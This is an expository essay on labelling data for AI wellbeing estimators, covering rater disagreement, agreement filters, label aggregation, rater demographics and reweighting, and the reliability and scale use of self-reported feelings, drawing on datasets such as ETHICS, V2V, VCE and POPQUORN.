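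Each comparison also provides little information. V2V's training set has 11,038 comparisons for 16,125 videos, so the average video appears in about 1.4 of them. A model can work with so few because it learns what similar videos have in common, but the labels alone provide very little evidence of where a particular video belongs in the overall order.

The choice of pairs matters at least as much. ETHICS mostly compares variations on one situation, such as two first dates or two visits to the dentist. This tests whether a model detects small differences, but it provides few direct comparisons between different kinds of situation, such as a bad date and a toothache. The model has to infer those comparisons, and it can get them badly wrong. RoBERTa-large, for example, gave a higher score to everyone on Earth dying than to "I got into a severe car accident." An agent that uses an estimator to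 choose between very different actions depends on comparisons of this kind.

Language models seem to gain little from comparing scenarios in pairs rather than judging each one separately. Freire and colleagues expected their method to work better on the difference between two scenarios' representations than on each scenario separately. It did only slightly better, and they have little confidence in the result. Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-3 rate scenarios one at a time from 1 to 10, guided by a few example ratings that they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Its ratings put 73.7% of the ordinary test pairs in the correct order, about as many as BERT-large, which had trained on the full set of comparisons.

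A builder could combine formats by having raters compare pairs drawn from different kinds of situation and also rate some of the same situations on a scale with a marked neutral point. The comparisons would help rank the situations, and the ratings would show roughly where unpleasant ends and pleasant begins. V2V went partway toward this by offering four answers that separated strong preferences from slight ones, but the models were trained only on which video raters preferred.

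### How much context raters see

A rater who reads one sentence about a date has to imagine the rest of the date. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin relabelled 100 ETHICS pairs and thought that 17% needed more context, compared with 8% of the prompts about moral duties. They disagreed with the workers on 19% of the pairs, which may include some of those they thought needed more context.

With a sample of 100 pairs, the true rate of disagreement across the dataset could plausibly be between about 12% and 28%. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's training in philosophy gives them no special knowledge of what a typical American enjoys, though they regard their labels as more expert than the workers'. Still, a model that matched every ETHICS label in their sample would get a perfect score while disagreeing with these two careful readers on about one pair in five.

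More context should help most when raters would otherwise make the same wrong assumption about missing details. If everyone who reads about the date imagines an overbearing mother, adding more raters won't correct the error, but a few sentences about how she behaved might. For real events, a builder can show raters the whole account or video, even if the estimator will later see only a summary, so that the labels don't depend on guesses about what the summary left out. Invented scenarios like those in ETHICS have no further facts, so the writer has to include the detail from the start.

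Raters also need a way to say that they can't tell. VCE's workers could mark a video as impossible to understand without its sound, which is better than forcing them to guess. But if the builder discards the marked situations, the dataset will lose the ones that outsiders find hardest to read, where a first-person report would be most useful.

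## Disagreement among raters and the make-up of the rater pool

Suppose five annotators read about a first date that one person's mother joins, and they rate its pleasantness 7, 7, 6, 2 and 2. The low ratings could come from people who clicked without reading, people who imagined a more overbearing mother than the others did, or people who would hate any date with a parent at the table. A model builder can safely discard the careless ratings, but discarding the other low ratings would remove evidence that the description is too short or that people's experiences differ.

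### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

Careless raters disagree with other people about almost everything, and often with their own earlier answers, so builders can catch them by repeating a few situations later in the task. Builders can also estimate each rater's competence from how well their answers match everyone else's. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, did this in a pilot for one part of POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people, and removed one of the eight pilot raters. But this method can give low scores to people with unusual tastes. Someone who dislikes parties will look incompetent next to eight people who love them, although repeating the question would show that this person answers consistently.

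Raters disagree about some situations because the descriptions leave out context. To test for this, a builder could show half the raters a short description and the other half a fuller one. If the ratings of the fuller version are closer together, the raters who saw the short one were probably filling in the missing details differently.

Whether the remaining disagreement reflects error depends on what raters were asked. Careful, well-informed raters who disagree about how they themselves would feel can all be right, because people enjoy different things, but if they disagree about how a typical person would feel, some of them must be wrong. Pei and Jurgens conclude that differences between groups on subjective tasks are valid differences in views, which makes sense for a question like how offensive a comment seems. But they also gave people reading-comprehension questions, which have correct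 answers, and accuracy varied with age, race and education. So a difference between groups can reflect skill at the task as well as differing views.

Averaged ratings can be useful even when individual raters often disagree. For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters) was only 0.29. Yet the average of about nine ratings per comment correlated at 0.67 with the comments' scores in an earlier dataset that used a different rating method.

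### What an agreement filter removes

V2V contains only pairs of videos that at least eight of nine workers put in the same order. Suppose a share p of people would choose one order, and nine of them vote independently. Leaving aside V2V's early stop after six votes, the chance that eight or nine choose that order is:

chance of keeping the pair = p⁹ + 9p⁸(1 − p)

If 95% of people agree, the chance is 0.63 + 0.30, or about 93%. If 70% agree, it is 0.04 + 0.16, or about 20%. The table compares this with the ETHICS rule for a set of two scenarios, which required at least four of seven workers to agree with the writer's order.

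| Share of people who choose the same order (for ETHICS, the writer's) | Kept by V2V's rule | Kept by the ETHICS rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 60% | 7% | 71% |
| 70% | 20% | 87% |
| 80% | 44% | 97% |
| 90% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 93% | Over 99% |

The V2V figures include the small chance that eight or nine votes favour the less popular order, which matters only when raters are split close to 50%. The ETHICS vote removes few moderately contested pairs, so if the dataset contains little disagreement, that is mostly because the writers followed instructions to avoid controversial comparisons.

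A strict filter also raises a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that 95% of people agree on each pair in one half of the candidates, and 70% agree on each pair in the other half. After V2V's filter, the clear pairs make up 83% of the dataset. A model that matches the majority on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of contested ones would score 89% on the filtered test but 78% on all the candidates. V2V's best accuracy of 86.7% was measured on filtered pairs, so we can't infer from it how the same model would do on the pairs the researchers dropped.

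The test score also doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a contested choice. A model could be certain that everyone prefers a surprise party to a quiet dinner, but a filtered test would probably not include that pair, so the mistake would not lower its score. For one part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues kept a separate set of moral stories from Reddit on which votes had split between 40–60 and 60–40, to test whether models could detect disagreement. A similar set for pleasantness would cost little, since researchers who filter pairs have already paid for the votes on the ones they drop.

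Filters don't remove every situation that divides people, and which ones they remove depends on who is in the pool. If 10% of a pool were afraid of dogs and everyone else loved them, a pair that compares a friendly dog with a sunset would pass V2V's rule 77% of the time, with the dog lovers' answer as the label. If half the pool were afraid of dogs, the pair would pass 4% of the time.

### Combining the ratings that remain

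Dataset builders who keep contested situations still have to turn several answers into training labels. The simplest method is a majority vote, which works well when raters disagree because some were careless. If nine raters each give the right answer 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. When raters have different tastes, a majority vote hides how closely they were split, as the single label per pair does in ETHICS.

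With many possible labels, the winner may not even have a majority. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotion categories. Five raters read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and chose:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
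- approval and desire

The dataset keeps any emotion that at least two raters chose, so the consensus label is approval, even though three of the five raters did not choose it.

Kucharski compared each rater's labels with the consensus and found that most matched it poorly. A language model trained on the consensus reached an F1 of 0.46, higher than 87% of the raters. The model was trained on the results of the two-rater rule, while the raters gave their own opinions, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood the comments better than they did.

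The disagreement in this example may hardly matter for a wellbeing estimator, because nearly all the chosen emotions are pleasant. If the builder converted each rater's emotions to a valence score before combining them, the five raters would mostly agree. But one of Kucharski's readers interpreted the comment as two-thirds annoyance and one-third relief, which none of the five raters suggested, and only the person who wrote the comment could say whether that reading was right.

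A two-rater rule also gives more influence to people who tick more boxes, since they have more chances to match someone else. *P1SCO* (2026), which covers labels for the social dimensions of posts on Reddit, YouTube and Instagram, found that people under 25, men and US nationals tended to assign more labels per example. If emotion raters differ in similar ways, a two-rater consensus will lean towards the judgements of whichever groups assign the most labels.

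Some methods weight raters by their apparent reliability. Kucharski mentions the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's reliability while assuming that every item has one true label. That assumption is sensible for raters looking at X-rays, but when raters report their own tastes, the model will wrongly treat a consistent minority as unreliable and give their answers less weight.

Another option is to keep the whole distribution of answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did for VCE. This preserves minority answers, but 13 raters are too few to estimate precisely how common those answers are. If 20% of viewers would feel fear, the share in a sample of 13 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. If 7% would feel empathic pain, there is a 39% chance that none of the 13 will report it.

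The training method can remove rare reactions from a model's predictions. Mazeika and colleagues trained their VCE models to minimise absolute error, which favours the median label for each emotion, whereas squared error favours the average. If 5% of viewers feel empathic pain at a certain kind of video, slightly more than half of such videos will have no rater who reports it. The median label is then zero, so the model minimises its error by predicting zero, however many videos it is trained on.

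Pooling the answers also hides whether individual viewers had mixed feelings or different viewers felt different things. Mazeika and colleagues calculate a video's "emodiversity", which is roughly the number of emotions it evokes. A video that makes everyone feel equal awe and fear has an emodiversity of 2. So does a video that makes half the viewers feel only awe and the other half only fear, even though it is a thoroughly bad experience for the frightened half.

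Modelling each rater separately avoids this problem. The model takes the situation and the rater's identity, and predicts that rater's answer. The builder can then average the predictions over any group of raters, or use one person's predictions alone. But each rater has to label enough situations for the model to learn how they rate, and many don't. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), an Icelandic dataset of blog comments labelled for sentiment and emotion, 170 people supplied an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5. The less active half therefore provided at most about 12% of the labels. A model trained on such data could predict the most active raters' answers well but most other raters' answers poorly.

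Training separate models also requires the individual answers, which many datasets leave out. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) argues that developers should publish each annotator's labels, and their demographic details where this can be done responsibly. This seems right for wellbeing datasets in particular. Researchers who have the individual answers can later calculate a majority vote or a distribution, or apply a filter, but they can't recover those answers from a majority vote.

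### Who the raters are

ETHICS drew its workers from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. To estimate the influence of culture, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short example in the test set for commonsense morality. Their majority answer matched the dataset's label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many mismatches came from misunderstood idioms and other misreadings.

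The figure is evidence that workers in the two countries agree on moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to break into a building, but it doesn't cover the pleasantness pairs, which the Indian workers never saw. People in two countries could easily agree about theft and disagree about whether it is pleasant to live with one's parents. The moral examples had also been filtered to keep only those on which four of five workers agreed, which removed the most contested ones.

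A majority vote of ten people also hides much disagreement. If the same share of Indian workers agreed with the dataset's label on every example, a share of only about 74% would be enough for the majority to match the label 93.9% of the time.

VCE and V2V used about 400 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of them in the US. If the workers shared the VCE work equally, each would have rated about 2,000 videos, so one person's habits could affect many labels. Workers earned 35 cents per task, and a VCE task had 15 videos of about 14 seconds each. Even a worker who answered instantly after each video would have made less than $6 an hour, while POPQUORN paid $12. Low pay may encourage people to hurry, and it affects who takes the work.

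Mazeika and colleagues warn that the workers and the people in the videos may not represent diverse cultures, and that responses to some videos, such as political ones, can vary considerably between populations.

Sun and colleagues restricted recruitment for CAREBench to residents of the UK and US so that everyone would have similar English. They balanced gender across the people who reported their own experiences and the outsiders who rated those experiences, and the two groups turned out to be similar in age, country and personality. This makes it easier to attribute differences between their labels to whether the labeler had the experience. We can't tell from this sample how people in other countries would label the same events.

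### How much a rater's background matters

*Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (Ding, You and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about ratings of other people's feelings. More than 1,000 online workers judged how positive or negative speakers were in 500 short YouTube clips. Some saw the full clip, and others got only the words, the sound or the silent video. In every format, ratings varied significantly with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

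Ding and colleagues then scored existing models against labels from different groups of raters. Accuracy at telling positive from negative changed by up to 4.9 percentage points, which is more than the improvement claimed for most new sentiment models. Part of that change could be noise, since a subgroup has fewer raters per clip than the whole pool. But the effect may be larger for more complex emotions, because they chose positive against negative expecting raters' backgrounds to matter less there.

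Whether raters speak the dialect of a text can greatly affect how they label its emotion. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Three of the twelve raters were African American speakers of AAVE. They generally saw more emotion in the tweets than the other nine did, but the other nine saw more disgust in the tweets with many AAVE features. The labels from those nine also depended more on AAVE features that involve profanity.

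SpanEmo, a popular model, detected anger in 60% of the AAVE tweets that expressed none according to the AAVE speakers' labels. The figure was 25% for tweets in General American English, which all the raters labelled. Three people can't represent a whole community, as Dorn and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the raters had written the tweets. Whether raters who resemble an author read that author more accurately is a separate question. But an estimator that mistakes a friendly insult for anger would probably score a pleasant conversation as an unpleasant one.

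Other studies find smaller effects. In POPQUORN, a US sample representative by age, sex and race rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Men and women gave almost identical scores. Black raters gave scores 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters, the largest gap between racial groups. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. These are judgments of offensiveness rather than feeling, so they show only that background can matter.

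Pei and Jurgens' regression may also overstate the certainty of the differences between groups, because it adjusts for differences between comments but not between individual raters, each of whom supplied about 50 scores. A few unusually stern raters in a small group could therefore make it seem that the whole group rates differently.

Builders can't correct for background by assuming that a group is generally harsh or lenient. Black raters in POPQUORN rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, but rated emails as more polite. Broad categories can also hide large differences within a group. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of labelling a tweet as sexist, while annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in the comparison region.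 If the two effects multiply, a Black annotator in Africa would have about a third of the odds of a White annotator in the comparison region.

The same study found no significant effect of the rater's gender or age, and a tweet's content affected its labels more than who was rating it. The study presents the 74% agreement between men's and women's majority labels as a sign of consistency. That figure needs a baseline, because two groups of men would also disagree sometimes. A model builder can get one by repeatedly splitting the raters at random into two groups of the same sizes and checking whether these groups agree more often than the men and women do.

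*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* found no significant differences between men and women in most cases. Raters with similar demographics can still disagree. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the people who labelled emotions in *The Old Man and the Sea* were all women in their mid-20s, but they had different cultural upbringings and educations, and their labels differed substantially.

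Raters' backgrounds can have a real effect on their ratings and still explain very little of the variance. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points on average, and that all the ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1. A rater's group would then explain about 2% of the variance in the ratings. The average rating from a pool made up entirely of one group would differ from the average across both groups by only 0.15 points.

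Averages across many situations can hide much larger differences between groups of raters on a few of them. Women and men might give the same average rating to a thousand everyday scenes and still differ by three points on walking home alone at midnight. Finding the situations on which groups differ is therefore more useful for building a wellbeing estimator than asking whether gender matters overall.

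### Reweighting the pool

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose raters say how they themselves would feel in a situation. Group A makes up 80% of the pool and gives an average rating of 7, while group B makes up 20% and gives an average rating of 4. The pool's average is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. If the population is split evenly between the groups, each rating from A should have a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each rating from B a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which gives a weighted average of 5.5.

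As with skydiving, the right population is the people who will be in the situation. If group B is people over 70 and the situation is moving into a care home, hardly anyone in group A will face it soon, so the relevant average is group B's, which is 4. Reweighting to match the national population would still give a score too high for the people who move. Dorn and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they used only AAVE speakers' labels for tweets with many AAVE features.

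Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a form of reweighting that copies the ratings of underrepresented groups. In the example above, each rating from B would appear four times in the training data. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive, then deleted half of the more sensitive group's labels and replaced them with copies of the remaining ones.

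Models trained on the unbalanced labels gave worse estimates of the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and the difference grew as the two groups' ratings diverged. Copying the labels made the estimates about as good as those from a balanced pool. F1 scores hardly changed in either case, because F1 measures only whether a model calls a tweet offensive, not how many people it expects to agree. The accuracy scores for ETHICS and V2V have the same weakness, so a skewed pool could distort a model's wellbeing estimates without much changing the share of pairs it orders correctly.

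The results for hate speech, which was rare in the data, were less clear. Copying didn't improve the estimates across all tweets, though it seemed to help on the ambiguous ones. The simulation also made the correction easier, since the researchers knew which group each label came from and the deleted labels were just like the remaining ones. In practice, people over 70 who do paid tasks online may have little in common with those moving into care homes.

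Reweighting makes the average noisier, because it depends more heavily on a few people. For example, if eight raters come from group A and two from group B, reweighting for an evenly split population makes their average only as precise as that of 6.4 raters from a balanced pool. If each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, reweighting lowers the typical error from 1.02 to 0.59 when the groups differ by 3 points, but raises it from 0.48 to 0.59 when they differ by 0.3 points, as groups in POPQUORN often do. Across a large dataset the extra noise mostly averages out, so reweighting is more useful for training a model than for scoring a single situation.

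Weighting by population also makes less sense when raters judge a typical person, as they did for ETHICS. If one group gives a 7 and another gives a 4, both are estimating the same number, and the better estimate deserves more weight regardless of the group's size. Population weights help only if the groups disagree because their members are actually describing themselves.

Reweighting cannot correct a mistake that every group makes. Suppose members of group A would actually experience a situation as 7.8 and members of group B as 4.8, but both groups expect it to be 0.8 points worse. Their ratings average 7 and 4, as before, and reweighting for an evenly split population gives 5.5, while the true average is 6.3. Because the weights must average to 1, the estimate is 0.8 points too low whichever population the builder chooses. If raters in both countries shared such an error, the Indian workers'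 check could not have exposed it either.

A builder can detect some shared assumptions by changing one detail of a description and comparing the scores. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences from blogs by older adults and their readers' comments, replaced "old" with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. The tools were 66% more likely to score the "young" version as positive. The researchers also trained a model of their own and reduced the bias by an order of magnitude by changing which training examples they used.

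A wellbeing estimator is harder to check in this way, because age may really affect how pleasant a situation is. If the estimator gives a lower score to an old person's birthday party than to a young person's, we can't tell whether it has learned a prejudice or a real difference until we ask old people how much they enjoyed their parties.

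## Collecting first-person reports and their errors

A researcher who wants to know how much old people enjoy their birthday parties can ask them during the party, the next day, or whenever they happen to write about it. The researcher can also ask how satisfied they are with life in general. Questions asked later, or about longer periods, usually cost less, but the answers depend more on memory and judgement and less on how the party felt.

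### Asking during the day or the day after

In experience sampling, participants receive prompts at irregular times and record what they are doing and how they feel. *The Role of Affect Spin* describes earlier studies in which people rated their feelings four to nine times a day for several days. With six prompts a day, one person could supply 42 labelled moments in a week. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, call this method the gold standard for measuring feelings in daily life, because the reports depend little on memory and interpretation. But it is expensive and hard to run with large samples. It probably also misses some of the best and worst moments, since few people will stop to answer a prompt during a first kiss or an argument.

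The Day Reconstruction Method is a cheaper substitute. Participants first write a diary of the previous day, divided into episodes such as eating breakfast or commuting. They then describe each episode and rate how they felt during it. According to *As cold as a fish?*, the researchers separate the two steps so that people don't concentrate on the most memorable events. Participants also know they won't have to show anyone the diary. This may make them more candid, but it means a model can't use the diary as input and would have only their answers about each episode, many of which they choose from menus.

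Krueger and Schkade used this method with 229 employed women in Texas, who came in on two Thursdays, two weeks apart, to reconstruct the day before. Each session took 45 to 75 minutes, and the women earned $150 for completing both. They described about 14 episodes per session, so each labelled episode cost about $5.40 in payments to participants.

Krueger and Schkade calculated *net affect* from the ratings. This is the average rating for feeling happy, affectionate and calm, minus the average for feeling tense, depressed and angry, with longer episodes counting for more. They also calculated the share of the day in which a person's strongest feeling was negative. The second measure ignores intensity, so a day of mild tension can get the same score as a day of despair.

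Krueger and Schkade cite earlier evidence that day reconstruction and experience sampling give similar averages for groups of people. An estimator learns from the label on each episode, so similar averages are not enough. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* (Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies in which people rated the same moments with both methods. Agreement varied considerably with the kind of comparison. A builder who wants to use reconstructed days as a record of momentary feelings should therefore check how well the methods agree on individual episodes.

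### Asking people to label their own texts

The simplest way to get first-person labels for a model that reads text is to have writers rate their own feelings. For the Real World Worry Dataset, collected during the 2020 lockdown, Kleinberg and colleagues had participants rate their emotions, then write at least 500 characters about how they felt at that moment, and then write a tweet-style text of at most 240 characters. Rating adds little work for someone who is already writing, and participants have little to remember because the ratings concern the present.

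The dataset also shows that a text can leave out much of what its writer feels. Participants rated how well they had expressed themselves at an average of 7.1 out of 9 for the long texts and 5.9 for the short ones. The number of anxious words in a text correlated with the writer's self-rated anxiety at 0.33 for the long texts and only 0.18 for the short ones. Kleinberg and colleagues found that people often used the short texts to call for solidarity. One participant expressed pride in the health service and urged everyone to follow the rules, but revealed little about how they were feeling.

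All 2,500 people wrote about the same national emergency, so the dataset is more useful for studying how people differ in a broadly similar situation than how situations differ. One writer was six months pregnant and had a husband with asthma. A model could learn from such details why one person was more worried than another, but it couldn't learn how the effect of a lockdown on wellbeing compares with that of a divorce.

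Researchers can also ask people to label posts they wrote before the study. These posts are more natural, but the writers have to remember how they felt, and may instead infer it from rereading what they wrote.

### Asking about life as a whole

Life satisfaction questions are the quickest to answer. Krueger and Schkade asked the women how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole "these days" and gave them four possible answers. The Satisfaction with Life Scale averages people's agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life."

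The answers are poor labels for single scenes but more useful for lasting changes, such as moving into a care home, if the researcher asks before and after the move. Even then, other changes in the person's life can affect the second answer, so the researcher also needs answers from similar people who didn't move.

### Errors of memory and mood

Any report about the past can be wrong because the person misremembers it. Psychologists have proposed that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end (the *peak–end rule*), and give little weight to how long it lasted.

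If people remember an experience as the average of its most intense moment and its end, as the peak-end rule holds, the order of events would strongly affect their reports. Suppose a date has ten mortifying minutes at −4 and two pleasant hours at +3, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The average feeling over the evening is about 2.5 in either order. Under the rule, the date scores −0.5 if the mortifying part comes first and −4 if it comes last. A model trained on such reports would learn to give endings too much weight.

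Whether a memory that ignores duration counts as an error depends on what the model is meant to estimate. A hedonist wants the sum of the feelings during a date, so that memory is a bad label. A builder who wants to predict whether someone will go on another date may prefer the memory, because the person will decide based on what they remember.

Reconstructing a day should reduce this problem, since each episode is short and recent, but people still have to summarise an episode that may have had both good and bad parts.

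A person's mood when they answer can also affect the report. Krueger and Schkade cite experiments in which finding a dime before filling in a questionnaire changed people's moods and, in turn, their reported life satisfaction. They also cite two studies that estimated how much of the variation in measures of feeling and satisfaction came from the occasion on which people answered, with estimates ranging from 4% to 34%.

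### Reliability

A measure can only be useful as a label if it isn't mostly noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the true values stay the same and the errors on two occasions are independent, the correlation between people's first and second answers estimates the reliability of the answers. Krueger and Schkade calculated this correlation for the answers the women gave two weeks apart.

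| Measure | Correlation over two weeks |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.59 |
| Satisfaction with life at home | 0.74 |
| Net affect on the previous day | 0.64 |
| Feeling tense or stressed on the previous day | 0.54 |
| Share of the day when the strongest feeling was negative | 0.50 |
| Household income | 0.96 |

Few people's lives change much in two weeks, so the figure for life satisfaction suggests that single answers contain a lot of noise. Older studies that Krueger and Schkade cite found correlations of 0.40 to 0.66 when people answered a single question twice, an hour apart. Scales with several questions are more reliable because some of the noise averages out. Three of four studies of the five-statement scale found correlations above 0.8 over intervals of two weeks to two months.

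The correlation can also be low because people's feelings really changed. *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (Lucas and Donnellan, 2011) points out that the usual methods count real but temporary changes as measurement error, which makes the measures look less reliable than they are. This matters even more for net affect, because an accurate measure should give a woman different scores for a quiet Wednesday in March and a dreadful one in April.

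High correlation over time is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing a wellbeing estimator's labels. Krueger and Schkade found that feeling depressed depended more on the person, while feeling tense or impatient depended heavily on the activity. The feelings that depended more on the person tended to have higher correlations between the two sessions. But a model given only a description of the situation has a better chance of predicting the feelings that change with the situation. A better test would ask people about the same episode twice, a few hours apart, so that the experience is the same and only the answers can differ.

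### When the same experience gets different numbers

Two people can have equally pleasant evenings and still rate them 6 and 8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among the main reasons for scepticism about rating scales, along with the possibility that the same person's 6 means something different a year later.

In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues asked 128 people in the UK what they meant by the ends of a life satisfaction scale. For 34%, a 10 meant the most satisfied that any human could be, while for 42% it meant the most satisfied that they personally could become. Someone with chronic pain might give their life a 5 under the first definition and an 8 under the second. But only 70% of participants defined the two ends in matching ways, so some may have made up their definitions when asked.

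To measure such differences, researchers need questions that everyone should answer the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) call these *calibration questions* in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They asked online workers in the US to rate things like the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100, and analysed the answers of 3,358 people who passed their quality checks. If one person rates a circle 60 and another rates the same circle 75, the difference comes from how they see the circle or how they use the scale.

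Benjamin and colleagues found that a straight line describes the differences between people fairly well:

person's answer = shift + stretch × answer on a common scale

Suppose Ann uses the common scale and Ben has a shift of 30 and a stretch of 0.5. A very pleasant evening that Ann rates 80 gets a 70 from Ben, and a miserable one that she rates 20 gets a 40. An evening that she rates 60 also gets a 60 from him. Their ratings therefore match for some situations and differ a lot for others.

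The survey also showed this pattern. Many demographic groups gave similar answers to calibration questions with an average answer near 70, but they often differed on questions with an average near 55. This helps explain why adjusting for scale use barely changed the relationship between people's backgrounds and their life satisfaction, but changed parts of the relationship between their backgrounds and anxiety. An estimator trained on reports could likewise be accurate about pleasant situations and biased about mediocre ones.

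People use rating scales in partly the same way across topics. Those who gave higher ratings to circles and other shapes also tended to report higher wellbeing. The correlation was only 0.12, though real differences in wellbeing would hide some of the effect. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all the topics they tested. Correcting for both scale use and random error cut the variance of reported wellbeing by more than half.

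Researchers have more often used *vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whose wellbeing everyone rates. With vignettes, the correlation with people's own wellbeing rose to 0.39. Vignettes may capture rating habits specific to questions about wellbeing, but people may also fill in missing details from their own lives. A lonely reader might assume the person in the vignette is lonely too. Correcting for that reader's seemingly harsh rating would then remove a real difference in wellbeing.

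Vignettes may work better when they emphasize how the people in them feel. Samuelsson and colleagues gave half their participants vignettes about income, marriage and back pain, and 78% ranked them in the intended order. The other half read vignettes with more emphasis on feelings, and all of them ranked these in the intended order. The sample was too small to estimate how much scale use differed between groups.

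Benjamin and colleagues tested their correction on quantities with known answers. After the correction, people's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 matched their height in ordinary units more closely. But with only a few calibration questions, a corrected score for one person is still biased and noisy, so they correct statistics such as averages and correlations instead. This limits the correction's use for training labels, since most training methods need a label for each example.

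Persistent scale use can also make reports look more reliable than they are. When Benjamin and colleagues tested people again about seven weeks later, about half of the variation in their shifts and nearly 90% of the variation in their stretches persisted. Suppose real differences in wellbeing have a variance of 2, lasting differences in scale use have a variance of 1, and random error has a variance of 2. The correlation between two sets of answers would be 3/5, although only 2/5 of the variation would come from wellbeing.

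### Shared habits in answering surveys

How people use rating scales may also explain why their answers to different survey questions are so similar. In *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much*, Hobbs and Ong (2023) studied 1,044 participants in Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a national survey project. They had rated their wellbeing on scales and answered an open question, "What do you do to make life go well?" A 2019 language model estimated the probability that each written answer was about thriving, struggling or suffering, and Hobbs and Ong combined these probabilities into one score.

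They then compared each measure of wellbeing with 1,916 other self-ratings in the survey. The scale-based measures were statistically significantly related to 26% to 47% of these self-ratings, while the score for the written answers was related to only 1%. The scale-based measures were also much more closely related to self-rated personality than that score was. But all the measures were similarly related to people's circumstances, including wealth, marriage and health, and to their risk of dying during the study.

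Hobbs and Ong conclude that self-rated personality predicts self-rated wellbeing so well partly because people answer both kinds of question in the same way. Someone who avoids extreme answers will do so whether the question is about happiness or friendliness. Noise in the text scores is a less convincing explanation, because it would also have weakened the scores' relationships with wealth and health, which were only slightly weaker than those of most of the scales.

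The open question also differs from the scales in asking what people do, which invites them to mention exercise and may strengthen the relationship with health. A naturally cheerful person might mention gardening and never say how cheerful they are. The written answers are also only partly first-person labels, since a model had to score them. Its scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores (0.39, against 0.58 between two readers), and it seemed to treat mentions of religion as a sign of trouble. Hobbs and Ong suggest that it had learned to associate prayer with crises, while many participants were probably describing a daily routine.

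An estimator could learn people's habits in answering surveys along with their wellbeing. When Hobbs and Ong trained models to predict the scale-based ratings from the written answers, themes such as "Christian" and "grateful" predicted higher ratings. Faith and gratitude may make people happier, but religious people may also feel that they shouldn't rate their lives too negatively. A model trained on these ratings would raise its score for a grateful-sounding writer in either case.

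### How far people are authorities on their own feelings

Even without errors of memory or scale use, people may not know what they are feeling at the time. Someone at a dinner may realise only when another guest leaves that they have been tense all evening. A sceptic about introspection would say that the tension made the evening worse, so a wellbeing rating of 8 given during dinner was wrong. Someone who trusts introspection more could reply that unnoticed tension isn't unpleasant, and that the person is now reinterpreting a good dinner. More data won't easily settle this, because the dispute is about whether an experience can be unpleasant without the person noticing.

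Hobbs and Ong found that reports are related to health and mortality, which is evidence that the reports aren't just noise. This doesn't show that any particular report is accurate, and a tendency to complain could also be related to poor health. But doubts about introspection don't make outsiders more trustworthy. A stranger who reads about the dinner wasn't there and will probably imagine how they would feel, so their rating depends on introspection too.

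A narrower dispute is whether researchers can average people's answers. Averaging treats a step from 4 to 5 as the same change in feeling as a step from 8 to 9. Samuelsson and colleagues cite Bond and Lang (2019), who show that conclusions can reverse if the steps are unequal.

Suppose everyone rates a quiet dinner 6, while half of people rate a party 4 and half rate it 9. The party has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But if each step below 6 represents more than 1.5 times as much feeling as each step above it, the dinner is better on average.

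Defenders of averages argue that such large distortions are unlikely. Samuelsson and colleagues cite Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), who found that scales would have to be far from linear to reverse results. Their own pilot partly supports this. Participants' ratings of angles and shapes were close to linear except near the ends of the scale, and 56% said they used the life satisfaction scale linearly.

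However, when participants said what income would count as 0, 5 and 10 out of 10, the average answers were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000. The upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half, although a few enormous answers raised the average for a 10. If people's feelings about income rise more slowly as income increases, the two halves may still cover equal differences in feeling. The result at least shows that people don't space every scale evenly, so a builder should check whether conclusions still hold after moderate changes to the spacing.

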